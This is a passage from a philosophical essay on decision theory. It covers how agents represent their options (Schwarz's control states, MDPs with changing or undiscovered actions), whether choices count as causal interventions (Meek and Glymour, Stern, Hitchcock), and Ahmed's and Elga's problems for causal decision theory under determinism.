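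Herrmann offers a test for whether an agent regards itself as having partial control. For each of two outcomes, there must be some fact that the agent would prefer that outcome after learning. Learning the fact must also make the outcome more probable than it would be if the fact were merely true. A robot that prefers moving left only when its charger is on the left passes half the test if learning that the charger is there makes it more likely to move left. The test defines partial control precisely, but it uses probabilities that the agent already has, so it doesn't answer Schwarz's question.

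### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz starts his own model from what he calls control states. An agent's beliefs and desires produce a control state, which then moves the agent's body, shifts its attention or commits it to a plan. In a robot, the control state might be a current in a red wire. An agent doesn't have to be conscious of its control states or able to describe them.

For each control state $X$, Schwarz adds a new item $X^*$ to the things the agent assigns probabilities to. These items are the agent's options, and Schwarz calls them primitive option propositions or, for a robot, also motor commands. $X^*$ works like a label. It doesn't mean "I move left" or "I send a current down the red wire", and no ordinary proposition about the world follows from it.

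Although $X^*$ entails nothing about the world, the agent has beliefs about what will happen if it chooses $X^*$. Let $L^*$ be the robot's command for moving left. The robot assigns moving left a probability of 1 given $L^*$ and a clear, dry floor, 0.5 given $L^*$ and a clear, slippery floor, and 0 given $L^*$ and a wall. Combining these probabilities with its credences about the wall and the floor yields the 0.81. When its credence in a slippery floor rises, the same calculation yields 0.54. The robot can therefore work out the probabilities that Jeffrey left unexplained.

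The robot calculates the expected utility of each command using its probabilities given that command. Suppose moving left is worth 10, a failed attempt 0, and waiting for help 6. When the floor is probably dry, $L^*$ has an expected utility of 8.1, so the robot chooses it. When the floor is probably slippery, the expected utility of $L^*$ falls to 5.4, so the robot waits. Choosing $L^*$ makes the robot certain of $L^*$, and its wiring produces the matching control state.

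That certainty helps the robot to learn, because it knows which command it has just chosen and can observe what follows. Suppose it chooses $L^*$ and doesn't move. Its credence in a wall rises to 0.53 and in a slippery floor to 0.58. If neither the wall nor the floor changes, and each slip is independent of the last, a second attempt has only about a 24% chance of success. Over many attempts the robot can also revise the figure of 0.5 for slippery floors. Schwarz suggests that a robot could choose commands at random early on to find out what they do. Later it could generalise from what it has done. For example, if it has lifted weights both lighter and heavier than 18 kg, it can be confident of lifting 18 kg too.

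This also solves the problem of the marksman, who needed thousands of options that he could tell apart and be certain of, but had no descriptions for them. Each of his control states now gets its own label, so he doesn't have to describe it. Since the labels entail nothing about his joints or the target, he can be certain which option he has chosen and still doubt that he will hit it.

The model has drawbacks. Jeffrey wanted an agent's choices to be ordinary propositions about nature, but Schwarz accepts that $X^*$ isn't a way the world could be. Someone modelling an agent also needs a list of its control states, which nobody has for a human being. And an economist who wants to infer people's desires from their choices can't treat the labels as the things people prefer. The same command may make someone say "yes" to an offer of cake or an offer of mud, and most people would choose it only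 when offered cake.

Schwarz doesn't propose writing such labels in decision tables. The label "Turn left" is usually good enough, because the chance of sudden paralysis rarely affects which option is best.

### Transition models

Schwarz's robot resembles the agents that computer scientists describe with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of options, and a reward for each step from one state to another. Its transition model gives the probability $P(s,s',a)$ that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent chooses $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and choice. Computer scientists call the options "actions", although a robot can choose the action "left" and stay where it is.

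The robot's transition model for "left" is as follows.

| Present state | Probability of moving left | Probability of staying in place |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 1 | 0 |
| Clear and slippery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Against a wall | 0 | 1 |

An agent in a basic MDP can see which state it is in, but the robot can't, so it has to average over the rows using its credences. Agents do the same in an extension called a partially observable MDP.

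A transition model drops the assumption that deciding on an act is enough to bring it about, but it still gives the agent a complete list of commands. It also needs many probabilities, such as 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 for 100 states and 10 options. An agent can learn these by trial and error. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) describes RMAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz that treats every option the agent has not tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. This makes the agent try the option, and after enough trials the agent replaces the optimistic guess with the frequencies it has observed.

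### Options that come and go

The list of options can itself change by chance. When a website chooses which advertisement to show, an advertiser's budget may have run out since the last visitor. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) extends MDPs to such cases. Whenever the agent reaches a state, chance determines which options are available, and the agent sees them before it chooses.

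Their example has two places. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and either choice earns 0.5. In the second, "Up" and "Down" both lead back to the first. "Up" earns 1 but is available only with probability $p$, while "Down" earns nothing and is always available. An agent that plans as if "Up" were always available will move back and forth, expecting an average of 0.75 per step. It will get an average of (0.5 + $p$)/2, which is 0.35 if $p$ is 0.2. Always staying at the first place earns 0.5, so travelling is better only if $p$ is above 0.5.

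Boutilier and colleagues prove that the state does not need to include the list of available options. The value of taking an option does not depend on which others are available at the time, so the best policy is a ranking for each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked option it can. Adding the list to the state would turn the model back into an ordinary MDP, but 20 options have 2²⁰ possible subsets, so there could be over a million times as many states.

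To work out the rankings, the agent needs to know how likely each option is to be available. Boutilier and colleagues show that if options are available independently of one another, the agent can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the probabilities are unknown, it can use samples of past lists of available options to find an approximately best policy. Although the agent in this model no longer knows which options it will have later, it always knows which ones it has now.

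### Options not yet discovered

A person playing a video game for the first time may not know everything the controls can do. Halpern and colleagues model agents who know they may be missing options. Such an agent can always explore, which may reveal a new option. The function $D(j,t)$ gives the probability that the $t$-th attempt at exploring will reveal one, if $j$ options remain to be found and every earlier attempt has failed.

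How $D$ changes over time depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so the probability rises. For a mathematician looking for a proof, repeated failure suggests that there may not be one, so the probability falls. If the agent tests possibilities at random, the probability stays the same.

Exploring forever may not be enough. Suppose that an agent knows that exactly one better option exists and even knows how much it pays, but doesn't know what it is. If the probability of finding it on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the probability that $t$ attempts all fail is

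$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

This is 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.55 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. It always stays above one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the better option, however many attempts it makes.

Halpern and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities $D(1,1)+D(1,2)+\dots$ for a single missing option. If no attempt is sure to succeed and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX, a version of RMAX that also explores, will find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. It can do so in polynomial time only if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a constant discovery probability of 0.1,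 a single state and an overall failure tolerance of 5%, URMAX explores 44 times before it treats the set of options as complete.

The agent doesn't have to know how many options it is missing, but it needs $D$, which Halpern and colleagues treat as the agent's subjective probability. Schwarz's question to Jeffrey about where the probabilities come from therefore comes up again. An agent that searches at random through a finite set of possibilities it understands can calculate $D$, but a mathematician looking for a proof can only guess.

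*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applies the model to a humanoid robot learning to walk. A robot that can make 10 basic movements and combine up to 10 of them in a row has more than 11 billion sequences to choose from, most of which would make a walking robot fall over. The robot counts as unaware of a useful sequence until the robot simulates it or a programmer supplies it. In the experiment, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards, though only some of its gaits resembled human walking.

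The modeller must also decide how finely to divide up the movements. Rong and colleagues point out that a driver can take a gentle bend with a few coarse adjustments of the steering wheel, but a controlled skid requires exact timing. If the list of movements is too coarse, it leaves out the skid, but a very fine list may be too long to search.

### Is the agent still certain of its commands?

One objection to all these models is that they only replace certainty about acts with certainty about commands. Schwarz's robot assumes that it can choose $L^*$, and an agent running URMAX assumes that it can explore.

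Moving the certainty to $L^*$ makes a difference because being certain of $L^*$ rules out nothing about the world. To be certain that their arm will rise, people would have to rule out paralysis, and they don't have the evidence to do that. Schwarz adds that his design still works if a low battery stops the chosen command from activating the wire. The robot can treat a flat battery, like a wall, as one more reason why nothing might happen after $L^*$.

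Interference before the choice is harder to deal with. Schwarz imagines a demon that watches someone deliberate. If the person is about to decide to turn right, the demon makes them decide to turn left, and vice versa. Someone with good reason to turn left will therefore choose to turn right, the option with the lower expected utility. Schwarz excludes this case from his theory, along with the traveller's demon. The objection is partly right, because an agent can't always tell whether it faces such a demon.

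A model can represent some of this uncertainty by making the list of options random. Someone unsure whether they will be able to touch a spider tomorrow can then consider that when deciding today whether to book a course for people with arachnophobia. But once the spider is in front of them, the model assumes they know which options they have, so it can't represent their doubt about whether they can reach out.

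## What is gained by treating a choice as an intervention?

An agent can know exactly which options it has and still evaluate them badly. In Schwarz's example, Jack would take a limousine only if he were rich, and he isn't rich. If he reasons back from the choice to its causes, he will conclude that he would be rich if he took the limousine, and so should take it. But taking a limousine costs money and won't make him rich.

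Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* has a similar example, about someone who stays away from a cliff edge because they are afraid of heights. If they had gone to the edge, they presumably wouldn't have been afraid, and they would rather be at the edge without fear than away from it with fear. It doesn't follow that they should go. Both arguments assume the agent can choose the causes of the choice along with the choice itself.

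Treating the choice as an intervention cuts it off from its causes, which removes the obvious mistake in both arguments. Jack supposes that he takes the limousine with the bank balance he actually has, and the other person supposes that they walk to the edge as frightened as they are now. But this leaves a puzzle about what the agent is like after making a choice that nothing in its mind explains. Schwarz points out that someone who walked towards a cliff because of a glitch in the brain, despite having every reason to avoid it, would probably turn round at once and see a doctor. A person deciding whether to enjoy the view shouldn't have to weigh that.

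### One rule for both theories

Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their proposal, everyone ranks options by Jeffrey's formula, which conditions on the option. People disagree only about whether the option is an ordinary act $A$ or an intervention $I_A$ that brings the act about. If it is an intervention, the formula becomes

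$$EU(I_A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid I_A)\,U(I_A\ \&\ S_i).$$

A smoker who regards smoking as an ordinary act conditions on smoking and gets EDT's advice, while one who regards the decision as an intervention conditions on the intervention and gets CDT's. Meek and Glymour think the correct calculation depends on the causes involved in the particular decision.

If choices can correctly be treated as interventions, a disagreement between intuitions about rationality becomes a question about causes, which evidence can help to answer. A causal theorist could also accept the attractive idea behind evidential decision theory (EDT), that people should choose whatever makes good results most probable.

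### Why an intervention is independent of what it does not cause

The proposal relies on the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom about causal graphs. It requires each variable, given the values of its direct causes, to be probabilistically independent of every variable that is not one of its direct or indirect effects. The philosopher Reuben Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates the condition with sales of sunscreen and ice cream, which rise and fall together. Among days with the same weather, the sales of one carry no information about the sales of the other. The condition is plausible only if the graph includes the common causes of its variables. A graph that included sunscreen and ice cream sales but left out the weather would violate it.

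Now add an intervention to the graph of the smoking gene:

intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

The intervention is a cause of smoking from outside the original graph. It can make the person smoke or abstain, and it affects other variables only through smoking. Nothing in the graph causes it, so by the Causal Markov Condition it is unconditionally independent of everything except its effects. Smoking is harmless in this example, so neither the gene nor cancer is an effect of the intervention. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.34 whether the person intervenes to smoke or to abstain.

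Smoking is still correlated with cancer, but the intervention is independent of cancer, so the recommendation depends on which of the two an agent's decision resembles. If it resembles the intervention, Jeffrey's formula favours smoking by the value of its pleasure, as CDT does. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where the intervention is independent of the prediction, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

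*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extends the proposal to decisions that involve crystal balls and time travellers. Stern reports that Hitchcock also defends the more general view that people facing a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit their assumptions about its causal structure and the question they are asking. Two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may find that only one of them has drawn an arrow from character to choice. This benefit doesn't require choices to be interventions, because a graph that gives a choice causes is just as explicit as one that gives it none.

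### Is a decision always an intervention?

Pearl holds, as a matter of common sense, that people should always regard their decisions as interventions. But in Newcomb's problem, an agent who does so must regard the predictor as unable to predict the decision. Yet the agent knows the predictor is very reliable and, as Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, has no reason to think this occasion is an exception.

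Causal theorists can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then ignore the possibility that they are not intervening, even if this is almost certain. This position is consistent but odd, because the agent has to follow advice meant for somebody whose choice has a special kind of independence, while being confident that their own choice lacks it.

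Schwarz doubts that the necessary interventions always exist. Causal modellers use an error term to represent the causes that a graph omits, and this term must be independent of the causes that the graph includes. An intervention has to be one of the omitted causes. Suppose an agent's character fully determines which boxes they take, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its evidence about character is imperfect. The choice then has no omitted causes, so nothing can serve as an intervention on it. The agent still faces a decision, as does a robot, although hardly anyone thinks robots can act independently of their programs and inputs.

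Where omitted causes exist, they may be of the wrong kind. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles that sometimes make the hand reach for one box. These fluctuations are independent of character, so they count as interventions in the technical sense, which doesn't require the control that the ordinary word suggests. But they don't respond to the person's beliefs or desires, and it would be absurd to assess a decision by asking what a muscle twitch would be evidence for.

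Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that people should sometimes be unsure whether they are intervening. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, the errors give the agent no reason to think that the decision is an intervention, because nobody controls the air pressure by choosing boxes. Stern thinks EDT is right in this case to recommend taking one box, which has an expected value of $950,000, compared with $51,000 for taking both.

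The predictor's errors could have another source. Suppose 10 of 100 players have libertarian free will, meaning earlier causes don't determine their choices, and none of them knows it. The predictor is always right about the other 90 and can only guess about these 10, which again makes it right 95% of the time. A player should then have credence 0.1 in being able to intervene.

An obvious way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate each option's value both ways and average the results, weighted by the player's credence in intervening. Taking one box is better by $999,000 if the player isn't intervening, and taking both is better by $1,000 if the player is. With a credence of 0.1 in intervening, the average favours one box by 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $899,000. Even if the predictor were only 95% accurate about players who don't intervene, averaging would favour both boxes only if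 the player's credence in intervening were above 899/900, or about 99.9%.

Stern rejects simple averaging because of an example about Moriah, who is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but Moriah knows that the deficiency has no influence on her decision. An obsession with Halloween might influence it, and the obsession also makes children unpopular at school. Moriah can't be sure that she is intervening, because she might have the obsession. The half of the average that covers this possibility uses every correlation with yellow skin, including the one with fatigue, which she knows is irrelevant. Stern instead replaces yellow skin with her intention to dye it, and considers separately each hypothesis about what causes the intention.

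The philosopher Andy Egan has a case that is harder to reconcile with the view that every decision is an intervention. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like them dead, is fairly sure of not being one, and believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If we treat the decision as an intervention, pressing the button is not evidence that the agent is a psychopath. This implies that the agent should press it, but most philosophers think the agent shouldn't.

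Following Michael Dummett, Stern argues that a person who can't intervene still has a decision to make as long as they don't know what they will do and believe that they will do whatever they decide. This is a much better test for physical agents than whether they can intervene. A person waiting for a menu can usually tell whether they have made up their mind, but can't check whether some cause in a causal graph has already determined what they will order.

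### Evidence about the effects of a choice

Even if a decision is an intervention, it can be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Stern illustrates why with the example of Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with different suppliers, so contamination at one is independent of contamination at the other. But once Fiona has food poisoning, learning that her lunch was safe should make her suspect her dinner. Causal modellers call a common effect like her food poisoning a collider, because two arrows meet at it. Conditioning on a collider can correlate causes that were previously independent.

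Stern applies this to a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because smoking is a less dangerous cause of low weight than some genetic conditions are. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start? The graph is

intervention → smoking → low weight ← genetic condition

CDT should favour abstaining, because nothing she does now can change the baby's genes. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the condition has a probability of 0.1 and that a baby is underweight if and only if the mother smokes or the baby has the condition. Given the oracle's news, the condition is certain if she abstains, but its probability stays at 0.1 if she smokes. So Jeffrey's formula favours smoking, even though she treats her decision as an intervention. The Causal Markov Condition doesn't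 prevent this, because she has conditioned on an effect of the decision.

In a similar case that Stern takes from Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random, and someone sees in a crystal ball that their front door will be down by morning. If they kick it down themselves, the probability of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000. If they leave it alone, a burglar will probably break it down. Kicking the door down is therefore evidence that they won't be burgled, but it does nothing to prevent a burglary.

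Hitchcock's method sometimes gives sensible advice even when an oracle reveals the future. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that an oracle tells someone that their lungs will blacken whatever they do. The method implies that they may as well enjoy smoking, because intervening to smoke provides no further information about cancer. But if a gene also blackens lungs and separately protects against cancer, black lungs become a collider, a common effect of smoking and the gene. Given that their lungs will blacken, abstaining is now evidence that they have the protective gene. The method counts this as a reason to abstain, even though abstaining has no effect on whether they have the gene.

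Stern suggests treating the evidence as an intervention too. The pregnant woman would suppose that something outside the graph will make her baby underweight, whatever she does and whatever genes it has. The genetic condition then has a probability of 0.1 whether or not she smokes, so she no longer has that reason to smoke.

The drawback is that she has no evidence for this supposition. Stern admits that believing it wouldn't be rational for her, and says she should use it only when deciding. The justification is that a genuine choice must be independent of anything the agent already knows. Stern also notes that the need to set aside ordinary conditioning might be the start of an argument against CDT.

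The method is easier to defend in some ordinary cases. Someone might take a statistical model of smoking from a journal article and then learn from a scan that their lungs are already black. If the model has a variable only for the future state of the lungs, the person has to enter the news there. But the present decision won't be what made their lungs black, so they are right to treat the news as an intervention.

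### The two meteorologists

Stern's next example needs only ordinary uncertainty, unlike examples with oracles, which a defender of Meek and Glymour could set aside as rare. Two meteorologists, a pessimist and an optimist, forecast the weather for 31 July. Someone in New Orleans has credence 0.5 that the pessimist is the one who knows the true chances and 0.5 that the optimist is. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the optimist gives them 0.4 each. Both meteorologists treat the two events as independent, and the events have no causal connection.

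At first, this person's credence in bad air should be 0.6. On 31 July they look out of the window and see rain. Rain favours the pessimist, whose probability of being right rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Their credence in bad air in Shanghai should therefore rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. They are certain that the events are causally unconnected, yet one is evidence for the other. The Causal Markov Condition may hold for objective chances, but it doesn't carry over to the credences of someone who is unsure what the chances are.

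Stern points out that the example works equally well if the second event is a European team winning the World Cup, so it doesn't depend on a hidden common cause in the atmosphere. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu reply that the person should keep the two forecasts separate instead of averaging them into a single set of credences. Stern accepts that this is sometimes reasonable but denies that it is always required. For example, if someone has credence 0.5 that a coin is fair and 0.5 that it has two heads, a credence of 0.75 in heads is acceptable.

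Schwarz works out what happens when one of the two events is a choice. Suppose that a smoker has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. On the first, intervening to smoke and getting cancer each have a chance of 0.9. On the second, each has a chance of 0.1. On both, the two are independent. If the smoker intervenes to smoke, their credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and their credence in cancer rises from 0.5 to

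$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

The smoker's probability of cancer is 0.82 if they smoke and 0.18 if they abstain. With a pleasure worth 1 and cancer worth −100, Jeffrey's formula gives −81 for smoking and −18 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore comes out far ahead, even though the smoker is sure that the decision is an intervention and that it has no effect on cancer. Meek and Glymour's proposal fails as it stands, because accepting that one is intervening isn't enough to get CDT's advice.

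### Stern's Interventionist Decision Theory

In the 2016 work, Stern avoids the problem with a different rule, called Interventionist Decision Theory. The agent first lists causal hypotheses $K$. Each pairs a causal graph with a set of objective chances that satisfies the Causal Markov Condition. The agent works out how good an intervention would be on each hypothesis, and then averages the results using its present credences in the hypotheses. In the more explicit form that Schwarz gives, with $O$ for the possible outcomes, the rule is

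$$EU(A)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_O P(O\mid do(A),K)\,U(O).$$

The weights $P(K)$ don't change with the option, so it no longer matters that smoking would be evidence for the first hypothesis. Smoking gets 0.5 × (1 − 90) + 0.5 × (1 − 10) = −49, and abstaining gets 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50. Smoking is better by 1, as CDT requires.

The rule resembles David Lewis's version of CDT, but each of Lewis's hypotheses is too detailed for anyone to hold in mind, while Stern's need only cover the variables that seem relevant and their common causes. Stern's hypotheses are also more direct than the conditionals that some causal theorists use, since people can see that smoking won't change their genes even if they have no theory of what "if I were to smoke" means.

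The theory loses the simplicity of Meek and Glymour's proposal. Jeffrey's formula now applies only within each hypothesis, so causal and evidential theorists disagree about the rule after all. Schwarz observes that the theory is also causal in two ways, since it both fixes the weights of the hypotheses and replaces acts with interventions.

Schwarz at first thought that one of these devices was enough. In Newcomb's problem, fixing the weights of two hypotheses, that the opaque box holds the million and that it is empty, favours taking both boxes without any mention of interventions. He later reported that Stern had persuaded him otherwise. If a hypothesis makes the million certain, the prediction makes no difference to its probability, and standard causal models only allow an arrow where one variable makes a difference to another. So a standard model of Newcomb's problem needs a single hypothesis,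 in which the contents of the box depend on the prediction and the predictor has a known success rate.

With only one hypothesis, fixing the weights has no effect, and the recommendation to take both boxes depends entirely on the decision being an intervention. Schwarz thinks it can hardly be one. An intervention has to be an independent error term, but the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever they decide. If the decision is correlated with the prediction, it isn't independent of the other causes in the graph. Stern's theory would then favour taking one box because of a correlation that CDT is supposed to ignore.

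Stern could answer that such an agent isn't intervening and so should take one box. This is reasonable, but a causal decision theorist can't accept it. The objection is strong because it uses only the description of the problem, since a good predictor of decisions is by definition someone whose predictions are correlated with them.

### Constraints on the chances of choices

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern argues that an extra assumption would rescue Meek and Glymour's original proposal. Stern uses "chances" to mean objective probabilities that satisfy the Causal Markov Condition and take account of the agent's evidence. The meteorologists caused trouble because they disagreed about the chance of rain, so rain was evidence about which of them was right. If both had given rain a chance of 0.6, seeing rain would have favoured neither, and credence in bad air would have stayed the same.

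The point holds generally. Let an agent have credence $\alpha_i$ in each of several chance distributions $P_i$, all of which treat $X$ and $Y$ as independent. If they all give $X$ the same probability $c$, then the agent's own credences satisfy

$$P(X\mid Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(X)\,P_i(Y)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(Y)}=\frac{c\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(Y)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(Y)}=c=P(X).$$

So $X$ and $Y$ are independent in the agent's credences too. If $X$ is an intervention and every hypothesis gives it the same chance, making the choice gives the agent no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Stern considers two conditions on genuine choice that would guarantee this.

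- Chance Indifference: a choice is genuine only if $Ch(x)=Ch(y)$ for any two options $x$ and $y$ on the menu, where $Ch$ is the objective chance.
- Chance Transparency: a choice is genuine only if, for each option $x$, there is a number $n$ such that $P(Ch(x)=n)=1$, where $P$ is the agent's credence.

With two options, Chance Indifference requires each to have a chance of 0.5. Chance Transparency allows any chances as long as the agent is certain what they are. Either condition would rule out Schwarz's example, in which the smoker is unsure whether the chance of intervening to smoke is 0.9 or 0.1. An agent could satisfy Chance Indifference without knowing it, but anyone who believes their options have equal chances also believes they know those chances.

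Only Chance Indifference helps with oracles. Suppose the pregnant woman starts with a 0.5 chance of smoking. With the invented numbers above, her baby has a 0.55 chance of being underweight, and the oracle's news raises the chance that she will smoke to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The chances of her options are no longer equal, so she doesn't have a genuine choice. For Stern, this explains why a deliberating agent should disregard the possibility that the news is a result of the decision. Chance Transparency can't explain it, because she might know the new chance.

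Chance Indifference expresses the common thought that a choice isn't fully one's own if the chances already lean one way. Stern grants that any inclination may come from within the agent, so long as it doesn't come from earlier chances. This distinction is very hard to draw for a physical agent, because a person's habits, values and beliefs are inside the person and are also among the earlier facts that make one choice more likely than another.

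Someone who orders coffee on 19 mornings out of 20 seems to choose it each time. A parent who sees a child step into the road is almost certain to pull the child back, because the reasons are so strong. On Chance Indifference, neither choice would be genuine, and decision theory would not apply to either person. Robots' choices would not be genuine either, since AI designers, as Schwarz notes, take it for granted that they can predict a system's choices from its internal architecture and inputs. In general, the better an agent is at acting on its reasons, the less often its actions would count as genuine choices under this constraint.

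The constraint also depends on how one describes the options. Coffee must have a chance of 1/2 if the options are tea and coffee, but 2/3 if they are tea, coffee in the blue cup and coffee in the white cup. It is hard to believe that listing the cups separately changes whether a person genuinely chooses coffee.

Chance Transparency is easier for a physical agent to satisfy because it is compatible with strong dispositions. A robot's designer could tell it that it has a 0.97 chance of turning left. People rarely have such information. A smoker who doesn't know how strong the addiction is doesn't know the chance of lighting another cigarette. Stern suggests that the constraint might draw support from Anscombe's idea that people know what they are doing without having to observe it. But knowing that one is raising an arm is very different from knowing that the chance of raising it was exactly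 0.83 a moment earlier.

Both constraints also fail to answer Schwarz's objection about error terms. An agent facing Newcomb's problem could be certain that the chance of taking one box is exactly 0.5, and the predictor could still be right 99% of the time. The constraints preserve an independence that already holds on each causal hypothesis, but they can't create it where the decision and the prediction share a cause.

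Stern doesn't claim that either constraint is true. If philosophers of action reject Chance Indifference, Stern would accept that as the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations, made within the approach that was supposed to support them.

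## What goes wrong when an agent believes its choice is determined?

Someone is deciding whether to raise their hand. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world in 1900 together entail what this person will do. Suppose they entail that the hand stays down. The hand could then go up only if the laws or the state of the world in 1900 were different, and the person has no influence over either.

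Determinism is a problem for causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent compares its options while holding fixed whatever its choice doesn't affect. An agent deciding whether to raise its hand would compare a world in which the hand goes up with one in which it stays down, with the same laws and the same past in both. If determinism is true, no such pair of worlds exists. The agent faces this difficulty even if it has only some credence in determinism.

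### Changing the laws or changing the past

One version of CDT asks what would happen if the agent chose each option. Philosophers usually answer such questions by looking at the closest possible world in which the agent chooses that option, where a possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Suppose the agent actually keeps its hand down. David Lewis held that the closest world in which the hand goes up has the same history as ours until just beforehand, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws of nature, sends the hand up. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and lets the past differ in microscopic details.

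Lewis's and Dorr's accounts of counterfactuals both have odd consequences. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, and Nancy, who thinks the law has isolated exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had brought Frank a glass of water, Nancy would have been right. On Dorr's account, if someone had dropped a cup this morning, the early universe would have been slightly different. Dorr thinks the second consequence is harmless because people care what the laws are but rarely care exactly how particles were arranged long ago.

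In everyday decisions, neither oddity affects which option is best. They matter when an agent can bet on the laws or the past.

### Ahmed's two bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two such bets. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) gives a version of the first in which a scientist must end a paper by endorsing or denying L, a deterministic system of laws, and cares only about being right.

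| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

A scientist who is confident that L is true should obviously endorse it. Suppose the scientist's credence in L is 0.9, and they think they are equally likely to endorse or deny L whether or not it is true. On Lewis's account, endorsing L would be right only if L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it, which has probability 0.45. If L is true and the scientist is going to deny it, endorsing it would require a miracle that violates L, so L would be false.

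Denying L would be right if L is false, which has probability 0.1 (assuming that a different choice wouldn't make L true). It would also be right if L is true and the scientist is going to endorse it, because denying it would then take a miracle that made L false. That case has probability 0.45, so denying L scores 0.55 and endorsing it scores 0.45. Under CDT, the scientist should therefore deny a theory that they consider 90% likely.

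In the second bet, H is a proposition about the state of the world in the distant past. The agent is almost certain of L, and knows that L entails that they will keep their arm down if H is true and raise it if H is false.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent's credence in H is $q$, then under CDT raising the arm is worth $11q-1$ dollars and keeping it down is worth $11q-10$ dollars. Raising it is better by $9 whatever $q$ is, because nothing the agent does now can affect H. Yet if L is true, as the agent is almost certain it is, everyone who raises their arm loses $1 and everyone who keeps it down wins $1. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares raising the arm to betting that one isn't taking that very bet.

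Dorr's account gives sensible advice in both cases, since it holds L fixed and lets H vary with the choice. But it creates a similar problem for claims about the past. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a believer in determinism who has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, and who must endorse or deny that it was. If the past varies with the choice, this person may deny a claim about it that they think is almost certainly true, just as the scientist could deny the laws.

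### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, considers a very general class of accounts of what it is to suppose a choice, and proves that none of them solves the problem for causal theorists.

The proof uses supposition functions, which take an agent's credences $P$ and an option $A$ and return the credences $P_A$ to use when supposing that the agent chooses $A$. Elga requires only that $P_A$ obey the laws of probability and give $A$ probability 1. The value of an option is the average value of the possible worlds, weighted by $P_A$. Evidential decision theory (EDT) fits this pattern, with conditioning as its supposition function, and so do the versions of CDT that Lewis, Stalnaker and many others have proposed.

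Let $D$ be a deterministic theory in which the agent has credence above 1/2. The agent can raise a hand ($A_1$) or not ($A_2$). Let $H$ say that the world was in a state at the start of 1900 which, given $D$, entails that the hand goes up. (In Ahmed's second bet, H went with keeping the arm down.) The agent has the same credences in two cases:

- Betting on the laws: raising the hand endorses $D$ and not raising it denies $D$. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0.
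- Newcomb on the past: the agent gets $M$ if $H$ is true, and an extra $T$ for not raising the hand. Both are positive, and $M$ and $T$ correspond to the million and the thousand in Newcomb's problem.

The desired verdicts are that the agent should raise the hand in the first case, because $D$ is probably true, and should not raise it in the second, because that adds $T$ whether or not $H$ is true. The table gives the values of each option in the two cases, followed by the probabilities if we suppose the agent takes that option.

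| | $H$, $D$ | $H$, not $D$ | not $H$, $D$ | not $H$, not $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws: raise | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Laws: don't raise | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Past: raise | $M$ | $M$ | – | 0 |
| Past: don't raise | – | $M+T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Probability on supposing $A_1$ | $a$ | $b$ | 0 | $c$ |
| Probability on supposing $A_2$ | 0 | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

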